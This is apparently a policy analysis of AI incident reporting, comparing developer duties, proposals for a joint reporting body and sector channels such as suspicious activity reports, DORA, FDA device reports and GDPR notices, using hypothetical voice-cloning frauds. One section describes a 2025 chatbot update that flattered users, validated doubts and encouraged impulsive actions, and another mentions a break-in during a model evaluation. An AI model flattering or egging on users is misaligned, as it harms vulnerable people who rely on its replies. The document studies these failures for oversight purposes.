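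A case in Anthropic's report shows that a developer can see how people use the models it hosts, but not what they do with local models. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic detected the work and banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban interrupted the design work without stopping the surveillance. If the consultant had also used a local model to write the software, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect.

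California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to catch the largest ones. For fraud, this threshold may matter more than narrow definitions or reluctant developers. A program that only copies voices probably needs far fewer calculations, so its maker may not have to report to the state. Matias and Zhang object that such thresholds ignore how efficient smaller models have become and what agents can do with them. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, the setting in which people use it and the tools it can operate.

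A partial answer is that an open-weight model is easier to test than a closed one, because a regulator can download it and run the voice test without asking the developer's permission. If someone tested each new release, a jump in what such models can do need not come as a surprise. But the test would show only that the ability exists, not how many people were using it to steal from bank customers.

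Reporting along the supply chain might fill in some of that. In practice, it would mean collecting reports from hosting companies, software makers, banks and clinics, and the last two already answer to sector regulators. It would still miss criminals running downloaded models at home, because they would not file reports. It also isn't settled who should report what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as a matter for future work.

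### GovAI's seven recommendations

The GovAI brief, by Zaheed Kara, is an attempt to repair developer reporting in the EU and the US states. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution of actions to AI agents;
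5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and see that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

These would deal with much of the trouble over definitions. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, and under Kara's scheme it would be hard to argue that such an event fell outside the rules. Independent investigators and preserved data would also leave less to the developer's discretion. The safe harbour might reduce the fear of lawsuits, but it is difficult to design because victims will not want a company to escape liability just by reporting promptly. Open-weight models would remain a problem because their developers would not have the data to preserve.

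Kara writes about AI systems that misbehave, and his recommendations would do less about systems that obey the wrong person. In March the model worked as designed, and no agent escaped. A near-miss rule might lead the developer to report the first forged licence it blocked, if legislators worded the rule to include misuse. The lessons would then go to other AI developers, who could tighten their own safeguards. But someone would still need to tell the bank's regulator that voices had become easy to copy, and none of the seven recommendations gives anyone that job.

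## The view that regulators can notice if a common body joins their reports

A joint reporting body would receive or combine reports from several sectors and look for common causes. Supporters think each regulator already has a true account of part of what happened, but that nobody reads these accounts together.

Suppose such an office had existed in March, and the bank, the clinic and the telephone company had all reported their odd cases to it. An analyst would have read that callers had impersonated a bank customer, two patients and three telephone subscribers within five weeks. She might not have known about the developer's update, but she would have had good reason to suspect that voices had become easier to fake, and to ask for any recordings. She could also have checked whether the three people who complained to the data protection authority were the supposed holders of the bank's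 three untraceable accounts, which neither the authority nor the bank's regulator could have done alone.

This approach keeps the main strength of sector regulation, since the financial regulator would still deal with the bank. It also avoids two weaknesses of relying on developers. The analyst starts from the harm, so she can investigate even if the thief ran a downloaded model at home, and she doesn't need a developer to decide that the frauds are worth reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues for collecting reports from users as well as developers, arguing that this narrows the gap between what industry and government know and helps regulators coordinate.

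But an office can combine only what people have written down. The clinic's receptionist recorded nothing, so the analyst would have had no report from her.

### Proposals since 2014

The idea goes back at least to *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), which the law professor Ryan Calo wrote for the Brookings Institution. Calo began with Toyota drivers who said their cars had accelerated by themselves. The US road safety regulator found that floor mats could trap the pedals, but it lacked the expertise to rule out a software fault, so it asked NASA. NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they found no electronic cause.

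Calo thought that the government could not keep borrowing rocket engineers, and called its handling of robotics "hopelessly piecemeal". For example, drones and driverless cars raised similar questions about safety and privacy, but officials working on one rarely drew on work on the other. The proposed commission would have been a handful of engineers and lawyers who advised other agencies and, at least at first, made no rules. It would have pooled expertise rather than incident reports, so in the March case it would have helped more with working out how the thief did it than with connecting the bank with the clinic.

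Congress never created the commission. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* objected that such a body would not stay advisory, judging by past bureaucracies. Calo's paper gives this objection some support by describing the commission as the "kernel of an agency" that might eventually regulate.

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in the US Commerce Department, recommended that the federal government build up its capacity to deal with AI across sectors. The agency suggested keeping registries of AI "adverse incidents", high-risk uses and audits. In July 2025 Wei and Heim found that the United States had seen several proposals for AI incident reporting but had enacted none. That month's White House AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The White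 House has since asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI, though a body could keep a registry without making rules.

Two think tanks worked out the American idea in more detail. Dixon and Frase of CSET, at Georgetown University, proposed a "federated" system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). A central authority would set the minimum contents of every report, and individual agencies would adapt them to their fields. Companies would have to report some incidents and could choose to report others. Members of the public could also submit reports, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed a reporting hub backed by statute, so that it would not depend on any organisation's continued goodwill.

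The state laws that require developers to report put part of the CSET scheme into effect. But those laws do not combine reports from banks, clinics and telephone companies, and GovAI was still calling for independent investigations in September 2026.

The British version came from Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting* (2024), argued that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, and that the reports some regulators collected would probably miss new kinds of harm. The department should:

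- set up reporting of failures in the government's own use of AI;
- ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were;
- build the capacity to investigate, perhaps with a pilot database that could eventually take in every UK regulator's reports.

The government seems to have made little progress on this. In February 2026, Narayan still knew of no overall review of the gaps. In August, Schwab and colleagues found only one operative British provision on reporting serious AI incidents, and it calls for firms to have reporting procedures but doesn't call for any reports.

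Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested in October that willing countries and other parties start a pilot for AI incident reporting, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). The pilot would connect countries, which is a different task from connecting the regulators within one country.

### Nobody holds the composite picture

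Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gap exists, at least in the written rules. They found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and every reporting duty among them requires a single actor to report on its own affairs. Developers report on their models, businesses on the systems they run, online platforms on their services and public bodies on themselves.

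No provision requires anyone to combine reports from different developers or compare them across models, and no instrument creates a body to hold what the researchers call the "composite picture". If the same failure appears in several models, or several products harm the same group of people, nobody is responsible for receiving that information. The EU comes closest to a complete system, but its authorities still see reports from one developer at a time.

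The reports would be awkward to combine even if someone had that job. Only six of the 27 provisions set a definite deadline, and those deadlines range from six hours to fifteen days. Most of the others use words such as "promptly", adopt a deadline from an older regime or leave the deadline to future rules. Nineteen provisions state no consequence for failing to report.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that a better-resourced search, or one by native speakers, might find provisions they missed. They looked for rules that deliberately address general-purpose AI, so an office that already pools reports of fraud or cyberattacks for other reasons might not appear in their data. Their sample did not include the United States, but Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap in California's law, which has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

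### Who reports, and what is compulsory

Deciding to create a joint body leaves most of its design open. Wei and Heim drew lessons from nine US industries, and *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven reporting systems. Five of those eleven differ as follows.

| System | Compulsory or voluntary | Protection for people who report | Public access |
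|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system for drug side effects | Compulsory for manufacturers, voluntary for health workers and consumers | Health workers who volunteer reports have a shield from civil liability | Yes |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary | Shield from civil liability and, with exceptions, from penalties by the aviation regulator | Anonymised reports only |
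| Reporting under the US cyber incident law of 2022 | Both, once the final rules apply | Not settled in 2025 | Limited during investigations |
| California data breach reporting | Compulsory for organisations whose breaches affect Californians | None | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary | None | Yes |

The argument for hearing from many kinds of people is that each sees something different. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7% that others had filed. Similarly, in a voice fraud, the bank knows what the thief took, and the telephone company may know where the call came from.

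But people may not know which of many channels to use. A single point of contact would help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the agency concerned. Gailmard and colleagues also support some central intake, but would extend existing systems where they can. For instance, a report of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA, with a flag for any other agency it concerned. Existing channels seem better suited to the March frauds, because a receptionist who does not know that a call involved AI has no reason to contact an AI office.

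Deciding what people must report is harder. Legal requirements do produce reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's MedWatch database because the law requires it. In another study they cite, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% after states made companies report cyber incidents to state attorneys general. But companies exploit loose wording. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed the loophole.

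Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. They fear that broad criteria would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, and point out that the FDA's Sentinel monitoring programme started small and expanded as it matured. Starting narrow makes sense for a new office with few staff, but it would make a capability jump harder to notice. None of the twelve March events would be severe enough to require a report, so the office would have to rely on voluntary ones. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

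A joint body could avoid some of these problems by taking copies of what sector regulators already collect. For example, a bank may have to report a suspicious payment that no AI law would count as an incident.

### Whether the body that receives reports also punishes

The best-known argument for separating incident reporting from enforcement comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so it had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to penalise anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. India plans a similar national database of AI incidents, with no threat of penalty.

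The design does not always work. The US railway regulator copied it, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of them later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no staff unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes.

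There is also a good argument for sending reports to a body that can punish, because it can make a company fix the problem. Wei and Heim note that reports from the public to regulators have helped make products safer. But a regulator may not want to collect reports that make its own work look bad.

A joint body might not have to choose, because the sector regulators would keep their powers and the joint body would have none. But if a bank's candid account of a failed identity check could reach the data protection authority and lead to a second fine, the bank's lawyers would make the next account less candid. The rules would therefore have to specify what each recipient may do with a report, as the FAA's do.

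### Who may read the reports

Open records let outsiders find things that officials miss. Researchers have searched the FDA's public data for drug interactions and rare side effects. Gailmard and colleagues describe a partnership called RADAR, in which academics identified some adverse drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone. An independent researcher might likewise notice voice fraud spreading from banks to clinics.

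But a fraud report is more sensitive than a report of a rash. It may name a victim or explain how a thief got past a bank's checks, which could help other thieves do the same. Wei and Heim warn that sharing information about security weaknesses, and perhaps about misuse of AI, carries risks that sharing ordinary safety information does not. People also report less when they fear the consequences. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

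The usual compromise is to give agencies the details and the public anonymised summaries. That would protect the customer who lost her savings, but an outside researcher could no longer tell whether the bank and the telephone company had reported the same theft. The joint body would have to match the reports itself, so the quality of its analysts would matter more.

### Who investigates

CSET wants an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents, like those in transport. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot regulate anyone. Wei and Heim think companies cooperate partly for that reason, and partly because they can take part in investigations and learn what investigators find. A regulator that investigates an incident may have to consider whether its own rules were at fault.

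But a crash board may be the wrong model for a capability jump. It can spend a year on one aircraft because the accident is severe and the wreckage is in one place. In March there were twelve small events in four fields, and none would justify such an investigation. Investigating them would be more like tracing food poisoning, where an official calls the people who fell ill and asks what they ate.

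Cybersecurity has a model closer to this. After a worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency worked with Carnegie Mellon University to create a centre that studies software flaws and coordinates the response to them. Its staff can look for the same flaw in many organisations without first deciding who was to blame. A joint body could start with a small team like this and call in a board for rare disasters.

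### Four objections

One objection is that an AI office with its own form would add to duplicate reporting, which is already a problem in US cybersecurity. The reply is that a joint body can get copies of the reports from the regulators. The US cyber incident law of 2022 works this way. A federal agency that receives a report has to share it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, and a council of agencies is meant to reconcile their reporting requirements.

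Regulators would still have to agree on some common questions to make the copies comparable, and these questions may become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

Cost is a more general complaint. When NTIA published its 2024 report, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that American businesses should spend money on engineers rather than "auditors and lawyers", according to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). Her target was the report's general emphasis on regulation, and her objection has less force against an office that mostly reads what firms already file. Such an office need not be large, given that the US AI Safety Institute had wider duties and a budget of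 $10 million in 2024. But nobody has shown that the benefits would exceed the costs. Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis, and they accept that other methods might work better.

The objection about a flood of weak reports is harder to answer. Wei and Heim describe systems with several levels, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, in which the lower levels pass on only what others can learn from. This reduces the number of reports, but it would defeat the purpose here, which requires the communications regulator to pass on many events that look as trivial as three SIM swaps and let the joint body filter them.

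*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that a reporting system in which AI agents file some of the reports would need such filters, along with ways to analyse reports in bulk. Software can now sort thousands of short reports cheaply, although someone would have to check what it picked out. Sorting the reports still does not show how common a problem is. Gailmard and colleagues stress that reports are of little use for judging the size of a risk without a base rate, such as how often people use the system in question.

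Finally, a joint body could make it unclear who is responsible. The financial regulator might stop looking for wider patterns because it sees that as the joint body's job, while the joint body might find a pattern but have no power to act on it. This is a realistic worry, because only four of the 31 AI-specific bodies that Schwab and colleagues counted have enforcement powers, and one of those four is only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

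Supporters can answer that responsibility is no clearer now, when nobody has the job of looking. They can also propose that the joint body must warn and the regulator must decide what to do. A law could give each regulator two weeks to answer a warning, either with a plan or with its reasons for doing nothing. If the financial regulator then left banks relying on voice checks, the record would at least show when it learned that the checks no longer worked.

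## What the reports to each regulator record, and what they leave out

Sector regulators and joint bodies both depend on what firms and the public report. The forms and rules for these reports are mostly public, so anyone can check whether they cover the facts needed for attribution. The table compares nine reporting channels. The entries for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reflect its rules as of 2025.

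| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Main contents | Where AI could appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity report (US financial firms) | A suspicious transaction, usually of $5,000 or more | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no suspect | Suspect, amount, dates, type of activity | "Other" boxes and a free-text narrative |
| Cyber disclosure to investors (US listed companies) | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Nature, scope, timing and impact | The description |
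| Major incident report under DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | An IT incident that passes set thresholds | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of discovering it | Clients affected, duration, countries, cost and, later, root cause | The description and root cause |
| Device report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Patient, device and event | The description |
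| Health data breach notice to the US health department | Improper access to, or use or disclosure of, patients' data | 60 days if it affects 500 people or more, otherwise after the end of the year | Number of patients, type of breach, where the data were | The description |
| Outage report to the FCC | A large outage of at least 30 minutes | Two hours for a typical first notice | Duration, users affected and cause | The cause and description |
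| Consumer complaint to the FCC | None (voluntary) | None | Type of problem and company | The consumer's own account |
| Breach notice under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours | Type of breach, people and records affected, likely consequences | The description |
| Breach notices under US state laws | A breach of certain kinds of personal information | Varies | Varies | The description |

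None of these triggers depends on whether AI was involved, so an official reading the reports will learn about AI mainly when someone chose to mention it.

### Inherited triggers

Legislators wrote each reporting trigger to catch a problem they already knew about. Data breach laws apply when personal data get out, and outage rules apply when people cannot make calls. A government that uses one of these channels for AI incidents usually keeps its trigger. Schwab and colleagues found eight AI provisions that use an existing channel for financial crime, cyber incidents, data breaches or online safety, seven of them in guidance rather than binding law. Unless someone rewrites the trigger, as Israel's money-laundering authority did, there may be no duty to report an AI failure that falls outside it.

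The position is similar in the United States. A company that discovers alarming behaviour while testing a model may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour caused no data breach, did not harm consumers or affect investors, and met no sector-specific reporting trigger (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026). The new state laws on developers are a partial exception. AI companies do have the same existing disclosure duties as other companies, so a developer that loses its customers' personal data has to notify them.

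It seems more practical to keep a reporting trigger that a bank clerk can recognise, such as missing money, than to make AI involvement the trigger. A clerk can see that $9,000 has left an account but may have no idea whether the caller's voice was synthetic. If only AI frauds had to be reported, the clerk would have to work out whether AI was used before deciding whether to file. With missing money as the trigger, the form could be used to collect evidence about how the thief did it.

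### What a bank writes about a theft

If the bank in the March example were American, it would report the emptied savings account to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects suspicious activity reports. FinCEN's latest filing instructions, published in April (FinCEN, 2026), require a bank to tick at least one type of suspicious activity from ten groups, including fraud, money laundering and problems with identification.

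The boxes mostly describe crimes and ways of moving money. They include 13 kinds of fraud, such as wire, cheque, mail and credit card fraud. No box mentions AI, deepfakes, cloned voices or synthetic identities. For the savings account, the bank would probably tick "account takeover" and perhaps "wire" fraud. For the three account holders it cannot trace, it could tick "questionable or false identification" and "identity theft". It would have ticked the same boxes if the thief had imitated a voice and forged a licence without using AI.

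The form records hacking much more precisely. A bank can enter internet addresses, suspicious email addresses, and the digital fingerprints of malicious software, with up to 99 entries for each kind of indicator. If two banks enter the same fingerprint, an analyst can connect their reports without reading the narratives. The form has no similar field for a voice. It has a field for the suspect's telephone number, which might connect two thefts by the same caller. But the number would not connect thefts by two criminals who had never met and were using the same voice tool, and someone would need to make that connection to notice a capability jump.

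Two careful banks could also report identical thefts differently if the thief used a cloned voice on the telephone, because it is debatable whether such a call belongs in the form's cyber-event fields. FinCEN (2016) defined a cyber-event as an attempt to compromise electronic systems, services, resources or information, or to gain unauthorised electronic access to them. A caller who persuades an employee to move money has not obviously done either. But the current instructions give the takeover of a customer's account as an example of a cyber event.

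The narrative is the most promising part of the report. FinCEN asks the bank to explain what was unusual and whether the activity was isolated or related to something else. If none of the boxes fits, it tells the bank to describe the activity in widely used terms under "Other". One bank might write "deepfake audio", another "AI voice", and a third "caller impersonated customer". FinCEN has given banks a common search term for deepfakes, which should help an analyst find the first two reports but not the third.

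Even a good narrative may not show whether the voice was synthetic, because the bank must not send its supporting documents. It can attach only a table of data, such as a list of transactions, in a file no larger than one megabyte. It has to keep the other evidence for five years, so if it recorded the call, an investigator could still ask for the recording and have it tested. But she would need a reason to choose that report from all the others about account takeovers.

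Some of the March events might not reach FinCEN. Most firms have to report a suspicious transaction only if it involves at least $5,000, alone or with related transactions. The threshold is $2,000 for money services businesses, such as firms that transfer money, and $25,000 for some crimes in which a bank has no suspect. Three fraudulent accounts that hold almost nothing may fall below every threshold, although the bank can report them voluntarily.

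The report could also arrive after all twelve events in the example are over. If the customer rings the bank on 20 March to deny making the call, the bank has until 19 April to report, or until 19 May if it is still trying to identify a suspect. It must telephone law enforcement immediately only if the violation requires immediate attention, as an ongoing money laundering scheme would.

### Incidents large enough for investors and financial supervisors

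Listed companies in the United States also have to tell investors about material cyber incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2023), introduced the current rule to make these disclosures more consistent. According to the SEC (2024), a company that knows an incident is material but does not yet know its impact should disclose the incident anyway and report the impact later.

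Few incidents pass this test. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had used the new disclosure item between December 2023 and February 2025, fewer than two a month. In early 2024 several companies used it for incidents they said had not materially affected their finances. Four frauds would not be material to any large bank, so these disclosures are unlikely to reveal a change made up of many small thefts.

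The SEC's form has no item for AI incidents. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,856 AI-related filings that 1,741 companies had made on it since November 2022. Most were about commercial agreements or financial results, and AI risks rarely came up. Of the filings a language model could read, it rated about two-thirds as positive in tone. This measure is rough, but it fits the impression that companies use the form to announce AI deals.

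Strauss and colleagues propose adding an item for AI incidents. A company would have to disclose, for example, that a model had mispriced its loans or that the company had lost access to an outside model one of its products depended on. Disclosure would be required only when an incident had a meaningful effect on the business, so a change in a model would not count by itself. The March update would produce no disclosure until the frauds had cost a listed company a lot of money. The proposal also would not reach private companies, unless Congress or the SEC changed other rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the researchers wrote.

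Another part of the proposal is more useful for noticing capability jumps. Companies would watch for unusual changes in their figures, including how well their fraud detection works. If the bank's voice check had caught 90 impostors out of 100 in February and 40 out of 100 in April, its staff would have good evidence that something had changed. A financial supervisor would have more use for this figure than an investor, but under the proposal it would only help the company's lawyers decide whether the company had a material incident.

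The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, measure size more exactly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds for a major incident. As Gomez and colleagues summarise them, they include:

- more than 10% of a service's users, or more than 100,000 clients;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in two or more EU countries;
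- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

Broadly, an incident that affects a critical service counts as major if it passes two of the thresholds, or if an intruder has broken in and might have taken data. Gomez and colleagues consider this a sensible compromise between the vaguely defined harms in the EU's AI Act and California's very high thresholds.

The March frauds still would not meet DORA's thresholds. If 400,000 customers use the bank's telephone service, more than 10% of them, or 40,000, would have to be affected to pass the first threshold, and the bank has only four odd events. The frauds might pass the financial threshold if the thief took a great deal of money, but they would need to pass a second threshold as well. The theft may not even count as an IT incident, since every system worked as designed.

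DORA has a rule for recurring incidents, which Gomez and colleagues used as a model for their criterion on incidents with a shared root cause. Every month, all but very small firms must check for incidents that have the same apparent cause but are each too small to be major, and treat them as one if they recur within six months. The rule could turn a series of small failures into one reportable incident, but only within a single firm.

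DORA reports also capture some AI failures better than others. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on reporting requires a firm to send a first notice, an intermediate report and a final report, and to indicate whether the incident began at an outside supplier. If a faulty update to a general-purpose model disrupted several banks, they might all name its developer in their reports. The developer of a voice tool used by a thief would not appear as a supplier, because no bank bought the tool.

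### What device reports show about AI

Medical device reporting is better than most other channels at catching near misses. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction to the FDA even if nobody was hurt, as long as a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. For example, if a nurse notices that an infusion pump has calculated ten times the right dose and stops it in time, the manufacturer may have to file a report. By contrast, the clinic receptionist who hung up on a suspicious caller had nothing to report.

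The standard form records a device's brand, manufacturer, model number and serial number, and has space for a description of what happened. The model number refers to the pump or scanner, not to any AI model inside it. If five manufacturers built products on the same AI model, and an update made all five misread a certain kind of scan, the FDA would receive reports about five differently named devices. Its staff could work out what the devices had in common only by reading the descriptions or asking the manufacturers.

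The descriptions in these reports are often too thin to show whether AI contributed to a problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, or about 25%. Another 148, or 34%, contained too little information to tell. Attribution was hard even though the readers knew that the devices contained AI, and it would be harder in a report about an emptied savings account, where the reader may not know whether AI was involved. These figures can't be used to estimate how often AI makes devices fail, since manufacturers may not report every failure and nobody checked the reports against the devices themselves.

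Many AI failures in medicine don't involve a medical device. If the clinic mailed the first caller the records of the patient he was imitating, that would be a health data breach. US rules would require the clinic to tell the patient within 60 days. But because the breach affected fewer than 500 people, the clinic could wait until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to notify the health department. Federal officials might not learn of a March 2026 breach until 1 March 2027. The notice would probably describe an unauthorised disclosure of paper records, which is accurate but doesn't show that voices have become easy to copy.

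### A chatbot that was not a medical device

An incident in 2025 shows what can happen when an AI system affects people's health but is not a medical product. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

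Suppose that on 26 April a man with bipolar disorder told ChatGPT he had stopped taking his medication and got a reply praising his courage. A week later, a hospital admitted him with mania. This patient is invented, but a real case like his would raise the question of who would receive a report about it.

The FDA's device reporting system is the most obvious place to report such a case. OpenAI had no duty to file the reports required of device manufacturers, because it offered ChatGPT as a general assistant, not as a treatment for any illness. The man's doctor could have sent the FDA a voluntary report, but only if she had learned about the conversation, suspected that it mattered, and thought of a chatbot as something to report to the FDA. Her ordinary notes would more likely have recorded, accurately, that a patient had stopped his medication and relapsed.

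The health data channels would not have helped either, because nobody had seen the man's data without permission. A hospital that loses a laptop containing one patient's name and diagnosis may have to report the loss, but no breach law would have required anyone to report that a chatbot had encouraged the same patient to abandon his treatment.

That leaves the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which accepts complaints from consumers about any kind of product. As Merken and Scarcella explain, it can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as misrepresenting how safe an AI system is. The man or his family could have complained to the FTC in April 2025, so it was probably the best federal channel. But the FTC is not a health regulator and would not normally have seen the hospital's records. The EU's reporting duty for developers of the most powerful models did not apply until August 2025.

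US regulators became more interested in the subject afterwards. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measured and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The orders covered information that only the companies had, and did not depend on the FDA's definition of a device. In November an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. The meeting was about products intended for mental health care, so it was of limited help with a general assistant that people consult about their illnesses anyway. Neither step required a hospital to report a patient like the man in the example.

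### Networks that work, but work badly

The telephone company in the March example moved three customers' numbers to new SIM cards. Its network was working, so it had no outage to report to the FCC. Outage reports are fast and detailed, but they cover problems such as cut cables, power failures and faulty software. The three customers could complain to the FCC, and one might write that the caller had used AI, but customers can rarely tell. The company might also have to report a breach of customer records if the impostors had got access to any.

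The best study of inherited triggers in this sector is *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), which examines India's main laws on telecommunications, cybersecurity and personal data. India is the world's second-largest telecommunications market, and Agarwal works at its Department of Telecommunications. Agarwal and Nene found rules with a six-hour deadline, but the telecommunications rules apply only to a "security incident", an event that poses a real or potential risk to telecom cybersecurity.

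In one of their examples, an AI system gives a particular group of a phone company's customers consistently worse service. The customers can still make calls, their personal data have not leaked, and nobody has attacked the network, so the problem is not an outage, a data breach or a security incident. The company does not have to report it under any of the laws that the researchers examined, even if it continues for years.

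They list eleven other kinds of failure that are neither cyberattacks nor data breaches. For instance, an AI system might restart equipment at the busiest time of day, or restore service to the wrong areas first after a storm. A model might also gradually get worse as customers' habits move away from its training data. An operator might notice and fix each problem, but a regulator would have no way to learn that several operators had the same one.

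The general cybersecurity rules are a little broader. They cover events that impair the availability of a service, so an AI error that shut down a whole network would qualify. Agarwal and Nene argue that the rules are still written for security problems, and they quote reportable incidents such as unauthorised access and the scanning of critical systems. They also doubt that the EU's AI Act would fill this gap, because its category for critical infrastructure requires a "serious and irreversible disruption", and much of the harm from poor AI management of a network would be minor and reversible.

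One proposal is to define a telecommunications AI incident in law. The definition would cover bias and unpredictable outcomes in automated processes, whether or not anyone intended harm. Operators would report high-risk failures to an existing government body, which would manage the data. This would capture many events that now go unreported, but it might also bring in many reports about slow connections unless the government set a minimum level of harm.

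The study analyses the law and lists plausible failures, not documented ones. Agarwal and Nene say operators are often reluctant to disclose such problems for commercial reasons, which makes it hard to find out how common they are. The definition focuses on AI that runs within telecommunications networks and services, so it would fit a biased traffic system better than the March frauds, in which the AI belonged to the callers. However, the researchers count AI-written phishing messages aimed at telecom staff as a cybersecurity incident, so an Indian operator could reasonably treat a convincing fake voice the same way.

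### Data that leaked long ago

Schwab and colleagues treat the GDPR as a mature reporting regime because it has a deadline, a named authority to notify and fines for failing to notify it. A GDPR notice describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. Organisations must also keep a record of breaches too minor to notify, which the authority can ask to see. That record could help an investigator who already suspects a pattern.

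In the March example, three people complained to a data protection authority because their names and birth dates were on accounts they had never opened. The thief might have bought these details from somebody who stole them from a shop three years earlier, so the complaints don't show that the bank had a data breach. If the shop reported its breach, the notice would have described the loss of customer records and perhaps the risk of fraud, but it could not have covered a model that did not yet exist. In March it became easier for a thief to use old data to pose as a convincing customer, and no breach notice covers that change.

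The US system is more divided. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information are exposed, and some also require a notice to a regulator, according to Merken and Scarcella. The details differ by state. Federal rules cover some industries, including healthcare and finance, but there is no comprehensive federal rule. An official tracking changes in identity theft nationally would have to collect notices that cover different things.

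### Reporting changes in a rate

Almost all of these channels are designed for events that somebody can date and describe. Gomez and colleagues point out that some AI harms, which they call "standing conditions", have no clear beginning or end. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. Many people may be slightly worse off each week without any one conversation that a company could report as an incident. A rule triggered by the existence of such harm would always apply, so it would be useless as a warning.

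A related problem was that the severity scales in their test had no way to add distress to emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Harm to chatbot users reached level three out of five in several categories at once but never level four in any of them, so it looked moderate on the scales even though regulators had plainly treated it as severe.

Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from finance, where firms compare their fraud losses with a normal level and issue an alert if losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how common, severe or widespread a harm is. A useful measure for GPT-4o might have been the share of conversations in which the model encouraged someone to stop a treatment. OpenAI could have compared that share in the week before 25 April with the share in the days after, without proving that any particular conversation had put a patient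 in hospital.

Companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's estimate of ChatGPT users at risk counted people who showed certain psychiatric risk factors. Anthropic researchers checked 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. They found a severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Because the two companies measured different things, nobody can add their figures together or use one to check the other.

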